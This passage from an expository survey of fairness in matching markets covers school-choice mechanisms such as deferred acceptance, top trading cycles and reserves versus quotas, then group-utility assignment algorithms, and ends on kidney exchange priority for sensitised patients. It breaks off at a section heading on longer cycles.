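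No other algorithm could do better here without creating justified envy or leaving a place empty. Student 1 is first in line at A and student 2 is first at B, so neither can end up at C. That leaves C for student 3, whose priority at A then rules out giving A to student 2. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) uses the same reasoning in a similar example. It also cites Michel Balinski and Tayfun Sönmez's 1999 proof that no mechanism always avoids both justified envy and Pareto inefficiency when there are at least two schools and three students, and priorities can differ between schools.

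### Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles

A mechanism is strategy-proof if no student can get a better school by misreporting their preferences. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students when they propose. As in a marriage market, the proposing side gets its best stable matching, so requiring stability harms students as little as possible.

Top trading cycles is designed for efficiency instead. Each student points to their favourite school that still has a place, and each such school points to the remaining student with the highest priority. At least one cycle must form. Every student in a cycle gets a place at the school they point to and leaves, and the procedure repeats with the remaining students. In the example, student 1 points to school B, B to 2, 2 to A, and A to 1. Students 1 and 2 in effect trade priorities, and student 3 gets C.

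The result is Pareto-efficient because students who leave in the first round have their favourite school, and those who leave later could do better only by taking a place from someone who left earlier. The mechanism is also strategy-proof because a student cannot break up a cycle that forms without them, and any school they could have traded for early on remains available until they leave.

Some cities, including Boston, once used a third method called immediate acceptance, which makes every admission final as soon as a school offers it. In the example, B admits student 1 and A admits student 3 in the first round, leaving student 2 with C. Student 2 could have gotten into B by listing it first. In a laboratory experiment that Che and colleagues cite, about 80% of participants misreported their preferences under this method.

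| Mechanism | Result in the example | Avoids justified envy | Pareto-efficient for students | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 1–A, 2–B, 3–C | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Top trading cycles | 1–B, 2–A, 3–C | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Immediate acceptance | 1–B, 2–C, 3–A | Not always | Yes, if reports are true | No |

Top trading cycles uses priorities, and a student whose favourite school ranks them first gets a place there immediately. When each school has one place, no other efficient and strategy-proof mechanism can remove some of its cases of justified envy without adding others. This guarantee does not extend to schools with several places, and it matters little in large random markets, where almost every student gets a school by trading and so may have low priority there. As these markets grow, the share of envy that is justified approaches the share under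 random serial dictatorship, in which students choose in a random order regardless of priority.

Most districts that have adopted a central algorithm use deferred acceptance. Che and colleagues know of only one exception, New Orleans, which used top trading cycles for a year before switching. They suggest that top trading cycles is hard to explain to parents, who may also object when a school admits a child with lower priority than their own. Deferred acceptance avoids such objections but can leave many students worse off than necessary. Doe (2025), in *A Unified Theory of School Choice*, cites an estimate that New York City could have given 4,300 eighth-grade students a school they preferred without harming anyone else.

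### Why improving deferred acceptance weakens incentives

If a district ran deferred acceptance and then carried out every swap that harms nobody, the mechanism would no longer be strategy-proof. Suppose student 1 in the example would accept only B and says so. Deferred acceptance gives B to student 2 and A to student 3, and leaves student 1 unplaced. No harmless swap can help, because student 2 would give up B only for A, which student 3 wants to keep. If student 1 instead falsely lists A and C as acceptable after B, deferred acceptance gives them A, which they can trade for B.

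Che and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof mechanism Pareto-dominates deferred acceptance in any market where every student is acceptable to every school. The proof follows the same steps as the example. Suppose another mechanism gives some student a better school, s, than deferred acceptance does, and harms nobody. Now suppose instead that the student finds only s acceptable and reports this. Deferred acceptance must leave them unplaced, because otherwise they could have got s in the original case by listing only s. Any matching that Pareto-dominates the deferred acceptance result places the same set of students, so the other mechanism leaves them unplaced too. But they could get s from it by submitting their original list, so it is not strategy-proof.

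The best-known mechanism for making such improvements is efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which Onur Kesten introduced in 2010. In the version where all students agree to waive priorities that don't benefit them, the algorithm first runs deferred acceptance and finds the schools that no student prefers to their own assignment. It makes the assignments at those schools final, removes the students placed there, and runs deferred acceptance again for the rest. In the example, no student prefers C to their own assignment, so the algorithm removes student 3, who was placed there. The second run then assigns student 1 to B and student 2 to A.

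Results with real parents are less encouraging. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) measured justified envy by participants' true preferences and found that it affected 14% of students under deferred acceptance, 29% under the efficiency-adjusted version and 51% under a mechanism based on ranks. Deferred acceptance would have produced no justified envy if everyone had reported truthfully, so some participants misreported their preferences even though the mechanism is strategy-proof. The efficiency-adjusted version produced a Pareto-efficient matching only 3% of the time. Its improvement over ordinary deferred acceptance was small and uncertain, while the increase in justified envy was much clearer.

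### Allowing some justified envy

Another approach is to decide which priorities matter. Doe distinguishes priorities that give a student a right to a place from those that only help ration places. When Boston considered top trading cycles, its superintendent argued that some priorities, such as having a sibling at the school, "should not be traded away". Living within walking distance might be a weaker claim, and a lottery number used to break ties is weaker still.

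Doe's algorithm runs deferred acceptance and then lets students trade places only within the same priority group. If all three students in the example are in one group at both A and B, students 1 and 2 may swap. Student 3 can object, but upholding the objection would make student 1 lose their place at B, and student 1 has higher priority at A than student 3. If student 3 has a sibling at A and student 2 does not, the algorithm does not allow the swap. A district must therefore decide in advance which priorities it is willing to override.

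Cho, Kimura and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and efficiency trade-off in two-sided matching*, instead limit how many other students each student may justifiably envy. A matching is envy-free up to k peers if no student has justified envy towards more than k other students. At k = 0 this is the usual condition, and at k = n − 1, where n is the number of students, every matching satisfies it. The swap in the example satisfies it at k = 1, since student 3 has justified envy only towards student 2. They set the limit per student because a limit on the total could leave one student with nearly all of the envy.

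The condition can still conflict with efficiency when there are limits beyond each college's capacity. Suppose n students apply to n colleges with one place each, but funding allows only n − 1 admissions in total. Each student's favourite college ranks them last, and the preferences and priorities are cyclic. One student must go unplaced. The others must all get their first choice, or one of them could move to an empty place they prefer. Each of them is then at a college that ranks them last, so the unplaced student has justified envy towards all n − 1, and the condition fails for any k below n − 1.

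Cho and colleagues propose two strategy-proof mechanisms for markets with such limits. In the first, students take turns choosing, in an order that the algorithm keeps as close as possible to the colleges' priorities. The result is always Pareto-efficient, but the amount of justified envy depends on how closely the colleges agree. In simulations with 200 students and 20 colleges, the largest number of people that any student justifiably envied averaged between 0 and 4. The second mechanism lets k students choose first and runs deferred acceptance for everyone else, so nobody can justifiably envy more than those k students. The early choices also show which colleges are popular before the organiser fixes capacities for the rest. Letting even a few students choose first substantially improved students' average outcome, although each simulated figure is an average over only ten markets.

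Counting people doesn't measure how strong each person's claim is. A student who loses a place to the next person in the priority order has a weaker complaint than one who loses it to the last person. Hamdan (2026), in *Very Justified Envy*, calls envy "very justified" only if the student's priority is more than k ranks higher than that of the student who got the place. In the three-student example, k = 1 permits the swap, because student 3 is only one rank above student 2 at A.

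Hamdan proves that, with n students, a Pareto-efficient matching without very justified envy is guaranteed to exist only if k is at least n − 2. Since the largest possible gap is n − 1 ranks, the district would have to tolerate nearly every violation to guarantee such a matching.

The proof uses three students who compete for two places, while everyone else wants a different school and gets it. Students 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, and student 3 prefers Y to X. X ranks student 3 first, student 2 second from last and student 1 last. Y ranks student 1 first, student 2 second and student 3 last. All the others fill the gaps in the middle. Four matchings are efficient:

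| Student at X | Student at Y | Student with justified envy | Gap in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, at X | n − 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2, at Y | n − 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3, at X | n − 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, at Y | n − 1 |

In the worst case with 100 students, every efficient matching therefore overrides a priority gap of at least 98 ranks. Many markets have an efficient matching that overrides only much smaller gaps.

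Hamdan also proposes a mechanism, k-threshold acceptance, that always avoids very justified envy. It works like deferred acceptance, except that an applicant can displace someone from a full school only if their priority is more than k ranks higher. Setting k = 0 gives deferred acceptance, and k = n − 1 gives immediate acceptance. The mechanism is strategy-proof only at k = 0 and guarantees Pareto efficiency only at k = n − 1. For values of k in between, it can even miss an improvement that harms nobody and creates no very justified envy.

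Hamdan simulated markets with 100 students and 100 single-place schools, drawing all preferences and priorities at random and averaging the results over 1,000 markets. At k = 0, 21 students got their first choice and nobody had justified envy. At k = 25, 38 students got their first choice, with 47 cases of justified envy and an average priority gap of 11 ranks. At k = 99, 63 students got their first choice, with 112 cases and an average gap of 31 ranks. The first 25 ranks of tolerance produced 40% of the possible increase in first choices, while raising k from 75 to 99 gave only three more students their first choice.

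These figures assume that students report truthfully, although with any k above 0 a student can sometimes gain by lying. The mechanism can also leave some students worse off. In the three-student example with k = 1, it assigns student 1 to B, student 2 to C and student 3 to A. Students 1 and 3 get their first choice, but student 2 falls from second choice to last. A safer method, which Hamdan takes from earlier work, starts from the deferred acceptance result and makes only trades that leave no student worse off and keep violations within the threshold. In the example, it would only swap the assignments of students 1 and 2.

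### Goods that carry no priorities

Some districts let students' own rankings affect their priority. In French-speaking Belgium, for instance, the usual priorities apply only at a student's first-choice secondary school, as *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities* (2026) describes. Such rules favour students who rank a school highly, but they also encourage students to list a safe school first. *The Limits of Rank-Dependent Priorities in School Choice* (2026) proves that this problem is unavoidable under its fairness conditions, because any strategy-proof mechanism that meets them produces the same result as ordinary deferred acceptance.

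Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez (2026), in *Rawlsian equity*, reverse the principle for goods without priorities, such as dormitory rooms for new students. They give the stronger claim to whoever ranks the good lower. Suppose a room is Ana's fourth choice and Ben's second. If Ben gets it and Ana gets a room she ranks lower, Ana can object that Ben received his second choice while she didn't even get her fourth. A matching is Rawlsian equitable if nobody has such an objection. If two people rank a good equally, a fixed order decides who has the stronger claim.

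Such a matching always exists. The organiser gives people higher priority for a good the lower they rank it, and then runs deferred acceptance. If A, B and C in the example were rooms without priorities, and lower-numbered students won ties, the result would again be 1–A, 2–B, 3–C. Student 1 would have the strongest claim to A because only student 1 ranks it second. The matching would again be inefficient because students 1 and 2 would both gain from a swap. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance makes that swap, but it allows some of the objections that the rule was meant to prevent.

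Students can also gain by lying under this rule. If all three students rank the rooms A, B, C, student 1 gets A, student 2 gets B and student 3 gets C. Student 2 can get A instead by pretending to prefer B, because A then appears to be student 2's second choice and everyone else's first. Ekici and colleagues prove that no Rawlsian equitable rule can be strategy-proof in general.

It is also debatable whether the rule favours the right people, because it compares how two people rank the disputed good, not how well off they are overall. Someone who gets their fifth choice has no claim to a room they rank first if its occupant ranks it second. Leximin on ranks would take the fifth choice into account, but people would have to compare whole matchings to check whether it had treated them fairly. Under Rawlsian equity, they can check by comparing themselves with one other person at a time.

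### What rankings leave out

Students who rank schools identically can still differ in how strongly they prefer one school to another. In an example from Che and colleagues, three students all rank the schools A, B, C, and the schools have no priorities. Students 1 and 2 value the schools at 4, 1 and 0, and student 3 values them at 3, 2 and 0. A lottery that treats everyone alike gives each student an expected utility of 5/3. If student 3 instead gets B for certain and the other two draw lots for A and C, each student's expected utility rises to 2. A mechanism that uses only rankings cannot identify student 3 as the one who should get B.

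Eraslan, Fox and He (2026), in *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice*, estimate the welfare gain from using the strength of students' preferences rather than only their rankings, for 898 students and 11 high schools in Seattle. Their baseline is probabilistic serial, which uses only rankings to give each student a lottery over schools. They compare it with mechanisms that use preference strength to maximise welfare under increasingly strict fairness conditions.

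When school capacities are the only restriction, the average gain is 0.053, measured as the increase in a student's expected utility divided by the utility difference between their best and worst schools. This is equivalent to moving 5.3 percentage points of a student's admission chances from their worst school to their best. It does not measure exam results or later earnings.

Requiring exact envy-freeness keeps 79% of the gain over probabilistic serial, or about 0.042. Envy-freeness here means that no student prefers another student's lottery to their own, regardless of school priorities. The 21% lost is a share of that gain, whereas the price of fairness defined earlier is a share of total utility.

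The strictest mechanism gives every student the same budget of artificial money to buy chances of admission at common prices. Since everyone could afford anyone else's lottery, the result is always envy-free, but most of the gain disappears, leaving an average of only 0.002. Finding the best such outcome is computationally hard, so this figure comes from the best outcomes the search found. The large drop suggests that, in Seattle, most of the loss comes from requiring equal budgets and little of it from avoiding envy.

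The estimates depend on how the researchers inferred students' utilities. In an earlier version of the study, Eraslan, Fox and colleagues (2022) assumed that each family had submitted the list that gave it the best expected result under Seattle's existing system. Many sets of utilities could explain the same list, so they drew from these at random. Using data on 964 students, they estimated an unrestricted gain of 0.077, of which 58% remained under envy-freeness, and an equal-budget gain of 0.016. The ordering was the same, but the sizes were quite different. Although students gained on average, about 22% preferred their probabilistic serial lottery to the envy-free one.

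## School places and student groups: quotas, reserves and group utility

School priorities apply to individual students, but a district may also want to help a group get into popular schools. Most of the theory divides students into a minority, which the policy favours, and a majority. A majority quota limits how many majority students a school may admit. A minority reserve gives minority students priority for a certain number of places, and majority students can take any of those places that minority students don't fill.

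Schools in Jefferson County, Kentucky, which includes Louisville, once had to keep their share of Black students between 15% and 50%, as Che and colleagues describe. *Effective affirmative action in school choice* (Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim, 2013) quotes a Louisville parent who sued over such a limit and said, "There were plenty of empty seats." In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled against the race-based policies of Jefferson County and Seattle, and districts turned to other measures of disadvantage. Chicago's public high schools set aside places for disadvantaged students, and a Chinese policy gives minority students bonus points in entrance exams, according to *A Stable and Strategy-Proof* (2025). Quotas also exist outside education, as in Singapore's public housing.

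### A quota that helps nobody

Kojima (2012) proved in *School choice* that in some markets an affirmative action policy makes every minority student worse off under any stable matching mechanism. The example for quotas has three students and two schools, with two places at school A and one at school B.

| Student | Group | Preferences | Priority at A | Priority at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority | A only | First | Third |
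| 2 | Majority | A, B | Second | First |
| 3 | Minority | B, A | Third | Second |

Without a policy, students 1 and 2 get A and student 3 gets B, so everyone gets their first choice. Suppose the district allows A to admit only one majority student. Student 1 has higher priority there and keeps the place. Student 2 applies to B and displaces student 3, who ends up at A. Students 2 and 3 drop to their second choice and nobody gains, so the original matching Pareto-dominates the one under the quota. If a first choice is worth 2 and a second choice 1, total utility falls from 6 to 4.

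The quota freed a place at A but sent a competitor to B, which student 3 preferred. Switching to another stable mechanism would not help, because there is only one stable matching in each case, with or without the quota.

Top trading cycles has the same weakness. Hafalir and colleagues give an example with one majority student, one minority student and two schools with one place each. Each student has top priority at the other's favourite school. Without a policy, they trade and both get their first choice. If a policy bars majority students from the majority student's favourite school, they cannot trade and both get their second choice.

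Pápai (2023), in *Axiomatic Affirmative Action Design in School Choice*, describes a property, now called minimal responsiveness, that Kojima first proposed. It requires that if a stronger affirmative action policy changes minority students' places at all, at least one of them is better off. No stable mechanism that uses quotas or simply raises minority students' priorities has this property.

### Reserves and the harm that remains

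Hafalir and colleagues propose replacing quotas with reserves. In their version of deferred acceptance, each school first holds its highest-priority minority applicants, up to the size of the reserve. It then fills its remaining places with the highest-priority applicants left from any group. In Kojima's example, if school A reserves one of its two places, no minority student applies for it, so A keeps both majority students and everyone gets their first choice.

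Under deferred acceptance, no student does worse with reserves than with the corresponding quotas, where a school's reserve is its capacity minus its quota. Any matching that is stable under the quotas is either stable under the reserves or can be made stable by moving students into places that the quotas kept empty, without making any student worse off. Deferred acceptance finds the best stable matching for students, so its result under reserves is at least as good for every student.

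Reserves also cannot make every minority student worse off than having no policy. If they did, each minority student could list only the school they would have got without the policy. The old matching would then be stable under the reserves, so deferred acceptance would give them all their old schools. They would all have gained by misreporting their preferences together, which is impossible under deferred acceptance.

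This guarantee protects only one minority student, and that student need not gain anything. Hafalir and colleagues show what can still go wrong with three schools that have one place each and all rank student 1 first, student 2 second and student 3 third:

| Student | Group | Preferences | No policy | A's place reserved | All places reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority | A, C, B | A | C | B |
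| 2 | Minority | C, A, B | C | A | C |
| 3 | Minority | A, B, C | B | B | A |

When only A's place is reserved, students 1 and 3 apply there and A holds student 3. Student 1 then applies to C and displaces student 2, who applies to A and displaces student 3. Student 3 goes to B, as they would without the policy. Students 1 and 2 both lose their first choice and nobody gains, so deferred acceptance with reserves can also choose a Pareto-dominated matching.

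One remedy is to make every school's reserve at least as large as the number of minority students it would admit without a policy. No minority student is then worse off than without the policy. In the example, those numbers are 0 at A, 1 at B and 1 at C, so a reserve at A alone does not meet this condition. Reserving all three places meets it and gives both minority students their first choice, but student 1 drops from first choice to last. Hafalir and colleagues recommend setting reserves from past data, because students could manipulate a system that calculated them from the current year's lists.

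Another remedy, which Pápai attributes to Battal Doğan, changes the algorithm. The new version identifies minority students who use a reserve to displace a majority student from a school and later lose that place themselves. It then runs again, treating some of them as majority students at that school. In the example, student 3 is one such student at A, and the second run restores the original matching. Doğan's mechanism was the first with minimal responsiveness. It can still choose a Pareto-dominated matching, because without reserves it is ordinary deferred acceptance.

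Top trading cycles with reserves always produces a Pareto-efficient matching. Each school points to its highest-priority minority student until it has filled its reserve, and students trade as usual. At least one minority student does as well as under top trading cycles without reserves, but others can do worse, even if every place is reserved. This is because a reserve that helps one minority student can prevent a trade that would have helped another.

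To see how common these problems are, Hafalir and colleagues simulated districts with 1,000 students, a fifth of them minority students, and 20 schools with 50 places each. Each school either reserved a fifth of its places for minority students or capped majority students at four fifths of its places. They varied how similarly students ranked schools and how similarly schools ranked students, ran 100 simulations for each setting, and reported the medians.

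When there was little agreement in either students' or schools' rankings, quotas made about 20% of minority students worse off than having no policy. With no agreement, switching from quotas to reserves gave 27% of minority students and 52% of majority students better places. Quotas did badly because small random differences in demand left some places empty, even though the quotas matched the expected number of majority students at each school. Compared with having no policy, reserves gave 5% to 40% of minority students better places, depending on the setting, and the number made worse off was not statistically different from zero.

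The advantage of reserves over quotas shrank when minority students had lower priorities on average, which is closer to the situation these policies address. Liu (2021), in *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice*, also proves that quotas and reserves produce the same matching under deferred acceptance if there are enough schools. The choice between them therefore matters most in districts with few schools, or where minority students would not fill the places set aside for them.

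### Maximising a function of group utilities

Quotas and reserves are set in numbers of places and don't measure how much students value them. A group could fill its reserve at every school while most of its members got schools they disliked. Santhini, Munagala and colleagues, in *Group Fairness and Multi-Criteria Optimization in School Assignment*, instead add up the utilities of each group's members and compare the totals. Their model ignores school priorities. It also treats students' utilities as known, which is reasonable if utility depends on something the district can observe, such as travel distance. Groups may overlap, so a student can count towards both an income group and an ethnic group.

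For g groups with total utilities U_1 to U_g, the objective is to maximise f(U_1) + … + f(U_g), where f is concave and never decreases. Because f is concave, an extra unit of utility for a group adds less to the objective the more it already has. If f is the logarithm, the objective is Nash welfare between groups.

The logarithm also guarantees every group a proportional share, at least 1/g of what it could get as the only group. Let V_1 to V_g be the group utilities at the optimum, and U_1 to U_g those from any other assignment. For now, assignments may split a student between schools, so the district can move a small step from the optimum towards the other assignment. The objective then changes at a rate equal to the sum of (U_k − V_k)/V_k over all groups. This rate cannot be positive at the optimum, so the ratios U_k/V_k add up to at most g. No single ratio can therefore exceed g, so V_k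 is at least U_k/g.

Suppose two students belong to different groups and want the only place at school A. The first values it at 10 and the second at 4, and both value school B at 0. Total utility is highest, at 10, if the first student gets A. Maximizing Nash welfare would split the place equally, which gives the groups 5 and 2 and lowers the total to 7, a price of fairness of 30%. But each student must be assigned to one school, so one group gets nothing unless A takes an extra student.

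Even deciding whether an exactly proportional assignment exists within the schools' capacities is NP-complete with only two groups. Santhini and colleagues therefore let schools exceed their capacities slightly. *Approximation Algorithms for School Assignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, sets out their faster algorithm in these steps:

1. Find the best assignment when students can be split between schools, and record the utility V_k that each group receives.
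2. Among the split assignments that give every group at least V_k, find a corner solution, which is one that is not a mixture of other solutions.
3. Fix every placement that is already whole, and repeat the second step for the remaining students until nothing changes.
4. Send each student who is still split to whichever of their schools they value most.

In the example, both students go to A, which takes one extra student, and the groups get 10 and 4. The last step cannot lower a group's utility, because the best school in a student's mixture is worth at least as much to that student as the mixture itself, so every group ends up with at least V_k.

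The number of extra places stays small because a corner solution contains few split placements. A link connects a split student to a school they partly attend. With g groups, a corner solution has at most as many links as split students, full schools with links, and groups combined. Each split student and each of these full schools has at least two links, because whole students fill whole places. Counting the links from both ends shows that these students and schools together have at most 2g links beyond that minimum. A full school with two links may have to take both students instead of one, so it needs one extra place. The total is therefore at most one extra place per school plus 2g.

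A slower algorithm replaces the allowance of one extra place per school with a limit on the total. It arranges the remaining split students and schools into chains in which each student lies between two schools. In each chain, the split assignment is a mixture of two whole ones, one sending every student to the school on their left and the other to the school on their right. A cake-cutting theorem shows how to cut the chain into sections, some going left and some right, so that no group falls below its utility in the mixture. Extra places are needed only around the cuts. There are on the order of g cuts in each of at most g chains, so the total number of extra places is on the order of g², however many schools there are. The running time grows exponentially with the number of groups.

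Santhini and colleagues tested both algorithms on 100 simulated districts with 1,000 students, 10 schools and 7 overlapping groups, using the logarithmic objective:

| Method | Average number of extra places | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum possible | 0.66 | 0 to 1 |
| Faster algorithm | 2.3 | 0 to 6 |
| Slower algorithm | 1.24 | 0 to 6 |

The theoretical limit for the faster algorithm was 24. Before rounding, most students had whole placements, and an average of only about 22 placements were fractional. Running the slower algorithm and finding the true minimum each took less than a minute on a laptop, so a district with so few groups could compute the exact answer. However, these utilities were random, and real families in the same area may have more similar preferences.

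If every student belongs to a group and the objective always rises with group utility, no assignment within the original capacities can Pareto-dominate the result, because such an assignment would score higher than the optimum from the first step. However, an assignment that uses the extra places may dominate the result. If two students each hold half a place at a school, the last step can send both elsewhere and leave an empty place that a third student would prefer to their own. The district could fix this by letting students move into empty places they prefer, which would never lower a group's utility. Maximin between groups can be wasteful even before rounding, unless leximin breaks the ties.

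### Setting requirements for each group

A district can also set minimum totals, such as a certain utility for each group or separate targets for academic quality and travel distance, and look for any assignment that meets them. Santhini and colleagues prove that if an assignment that splits students between schools meets r such requirements, they can find one that doesn't split students and misses each requirement by at most r times the largest amount a single placement can contribute. This assignment needs at most one extra place per school, plus 2r more.

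The algorithm may not fully meet the requirements, because the best school for a student on one measure may be poor on another. It can meet them in full if all the measures rank the schools in the same order for each student. For example, a district might want at least 600 students to get their first choice and at least 800 to get their first or second. Moving a student to a school they rank higher never lowers either number.

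This version can choose a Pareto-dominated assignment because it stops once it has met the requirements. Adding a requirement for total utility would rule out very wasteful assignments but not all dominated ones.

### Small deviations for overlapping groups

The limit on total extra places still allows one school to take most of them. Cembrano, Moraga and Verdugo (2025), in *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets*, limit the extra places at each school but let group utilities fall slightly below their targets. Students can belong to groups in several dimensions, such as income, ethnicity and gender, but to at most one group in each.

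Their method also starts with the best split assignment for a concave objective. It allows each school at most δ extra places and keeps each group's utility within α times the most that any one member could get from a place. With d dimensions and the same α for each, a suitable assignment always exists if

d/(α + 1) + 1/(δ + 2) ≤ 1/2.

The smallest values of α that satisfy this condition are:

| Extra places allowed per school | α with one dimension | α with two dimensions | α with three dimensions |
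|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 17 |

If a place is worth at most 1, a district with two dimensions and two extra places per school can therefore keep every group within 7 units of its target. That loss is small for a group of 500 students, but a group of five could lose all its utility. With the logarithmic objective, the target is at least a proportional share, where g is the number of groups across all dimensions. Neither α nor δ depends on the number of students or schools.

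The algorithm turns split placements into whole ones a few at a time. While a group has more than α split placements, the algorithm holds the group's utility constant. Once the group has α or fewer, the algorithm lets its utility change, because rounding those placements can change it by less than α times the value of one member's best place. The algorithm treats schools the same way, with a threshold based on δ.

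The formula ensures that the algorithm can always make further progress. Suppose there are F split placements. Each split student has at least two of them, so there are at most F/2 such students. Each protected group has at least α + 1, so each dimension contains at most F/(α + 1) protected groups. At most F/(δ + 2) schools are protected. If the formula holds, there are no more constraints than placements, and if the two numbers are equal, at least one constraint is redundant.

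Cembrano and colleagues prove that eliminating either kind of deviation can make the other arbitrarily large. Suppose there are n students, each forming their own group, and they all value only one school, which has one place. Each group's proportional share is 1/n of that place, so giving every group its full share requires admitting all n students, which means adding n − 1 places.

In an example of the opposite case, students and an equal number of schools alternate around a ring. The students come from two equally large groups, which also alternate. Every second school is good and the others are worthless, and each student can attend only one of the two schools beside them. If each school takes one student, all the students must move in the same direction round the ring, so one group gets all the good schools and the other gets none.

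The method can return a Pareto-dominated assignment, in which a student could still move to a better school without making anyone else worse off. This is possible because the method's guarantee allows group utilities to fall as well as rise.

### Stating a school's distributional goals

Overlapping groups also cause trouble for reserves. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Distributional Preferences for Market Design*, consider a school with two places, one reserved for a low-income student and one for a minority student. Four students apply, in order of priority:

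| Student | Low income | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes |

If student 1 can count towards only one reserve, the result depends on which the school fills first. It admits students 1 and 4 if it starts with the low-income reserve, and 1 and 3 if it starts with the minority reserve. If student 1 counts towards both, the school admits 1 and 2. But if student 1 then withdraws, the school admits 3 and 4, so student 2 loses their place.

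Echenique and colleagues suggest that the school should first state which groups of admitted students, or cohorts, it prefers. It can do this with a simple formula instead of a list of every possible cohort. They propose four axioms for choosing students on this basis:

- **Non-wastefulness:** the school leaves no place empty while someone eligible wants it.
- **Distributional maximality:** no other cohort of the same size has a composition the school prefers.
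- **No justified envy:** the school may pass over a student for someone with lower priority only if swapping them would not give a composition at least as good.
- **Path independence:** considering applicants in batches gives the same result as considering them all at once.

Their rule begins with the cohorts that fill as many places as possible and that no other such cohort beats on composition. It then goes through the applicants in order of priority and admits each one who fits into one of these cohorts alongside those already admitted. Suppose the school wants to represent both categories and counts each student towards only one. The best cohorts are students 1 and 3; 1 and 4; and 3 and 4, so the rule admits student 1, rejects student 2 and admits student 3. If the school instead scores a minority student at 1, a low-income student at 0.5 and a student who is both at 2, the only best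 cohort is students 1 and 4.

This rule always satisfies the first three axioms, but it is the only rule that does so for every priority order if the school's preferences meet two conditions. First, if the school cannot compare two full cohorts, their members must be able to form another that is better than at least one of them. Second, if two cohorts tie for best, there must be a one-for-one exchange of students between them that leaves both as good as before. If the only best cohorts were {1, 4} and {2, 3}, where the numbers are students, no such exchange would exist. Both cohorts would satisfy the first three axioms, so the axioms would not determine which one to choose.

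A third condition, which restricts how the best cohorts change when applicants join or leave, guarantees path independence. When every school's preferences meet all three conditions, the district can run deferred acceptance with these choice rules, and the resulting mechanism is strategy-proof. It is also the only strategy-proof mechanism that satisfies the first three axioms and never assigns students to schools they find unacceptable.

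At a single school where everyone wants a place, any rule that fills every place is Pareto-efficient for students, because admitting one more student means rejecting another. With several schools, the mechanism can choose a Pareto-dominated matching. If schools are indifferent between all cohorts of the same size, the mechanism becomes ordinary deferred acceptance, in which one student's priority can block a swap that two others want. Distributional goals can block further swaps, since swapping two students from different groups changes the composition of both schools.

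## Kidney exchange: priority for patients who are hard to match

Some people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would donate a kidney, but tests show that the patient's body would reject it. A kidney exchange lets these patients swap donors. It is a form of barter and not strictly a two-sided market, because every patient–donor pair both gives and receives a kidney. It still fits the model used so far, with groups of patients as the classes.

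Most of the research is about highly sensitised patients, whose immune systems would reject tissue from most donors, even those with a suitable blood type. Exchanges usually count patients as highly sensitised if doctors estimate that they would reject at least 80% of donors. Dickerson and colleagues report that these patients typically wait three times as long as others. They made up about 17% of adults waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor, but roughly 60% of patients in the national exchange of the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), an American non-profit.

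### Cycles and chains

An exchange starts from a compatibility graph, which has a point for each patient-donor pair and an arrow from pair i to pair j if donor i can give to patient j. A cycle is a loop of arrows in which each patient receives a kidney from the previous pair's donor. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. Each transplant needs its own operating theatres and staff, so most exchanges limit cycles to three pairs.

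A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who is not paired with a patient and gives a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's paired donor then gives to the next patient, and so on. If someone backs out, the chain stops, but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. The operations can therefore take place on different days, and chains can be much longer than cycles.

A matching M is a set of cycles and chains that share no pairs. Each arrow has a weight, and u(M) is the sum of the weights of the arrows in M. If every weight is 1, u(M) is the number of transplants.

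### Pairwise exchange: priority without fewer transplants

In 2005, Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver studied the simplest case, in which only two pairs can swap at a time and patients are indifferent between all compatible kidneys. *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2011) surveys the results. The central one is that every Pareto-efficient matching serves the same number of patients, the largest number possible.

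To see why, suppose that matching M serves fewer patients than matching N. A graph of the swaps from both matchings consists of separate paths and loops that alternate between the two, because each pair is in at most one swap from M and one from N. Since N has more swaps, at least one path must begin and end with a swap from N. Replacing M's swaps with N's on that path still gives a kidney to every patient on it who had one under M, and also gives one to the two patients at the ends, who had none. So M was not Pareto-efficient.

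A programme can therefore favour sensitised patients without reducing the number of transplants. It goes down a list from the most to the least sensitised patient and promises each one a kidney if some matching can serve both that patient and everyone already promised one. The result is always Pareto-efficient, and the method is strategy-proof. If all transplants count equally, the price of fairness is zero. Other patients can still lose, but each patient who gains a kidney because of the priority list displaces only one other.

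A programme that does not want to rank patients can use a lottery instead. The survey gives an example with 16 pairs, in which the largest matchings serve 12 patients. Pairs 1 and 2 can swap with several others and are in every largest matching. Without them, the other 14 pairs fall into six separate groups: three single pairs, two groups of three and a group of five. Each group has an odd number of pairs, so one pair is left over unless pair 1 or pair 2 swaps with a pair in the group.

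The fairest lottery divides this help as follows:

| Pairs | Help from pair 1 or 2 | Each patient's chance of a kidney |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None needed | 1 |
| 3 and 4, on their own | Pair 1 swaps with each half the time | 1/2 |
| 5, on its own | Pair 2 swaps with it 5/7 of the time | 5/7 |
| 6–8 and 9–11, two groups of three | Pair 2 swaps with each group 1/7 of the time | 5/7 |
| 12–16, a group of five | None | 4/5 |

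For any number k, no other lottery gives the k worst-off patients a higher combined chance of a transplant. This makes it the leximin choice, and Chang and colleagues explain that it also maximises Nash welfare. Here a single lottery satisfies leximin, Nash welfare and the utilitarian rule, which led to different choices in the example of the two posts at the start.

### Why longer cycles create a conflict

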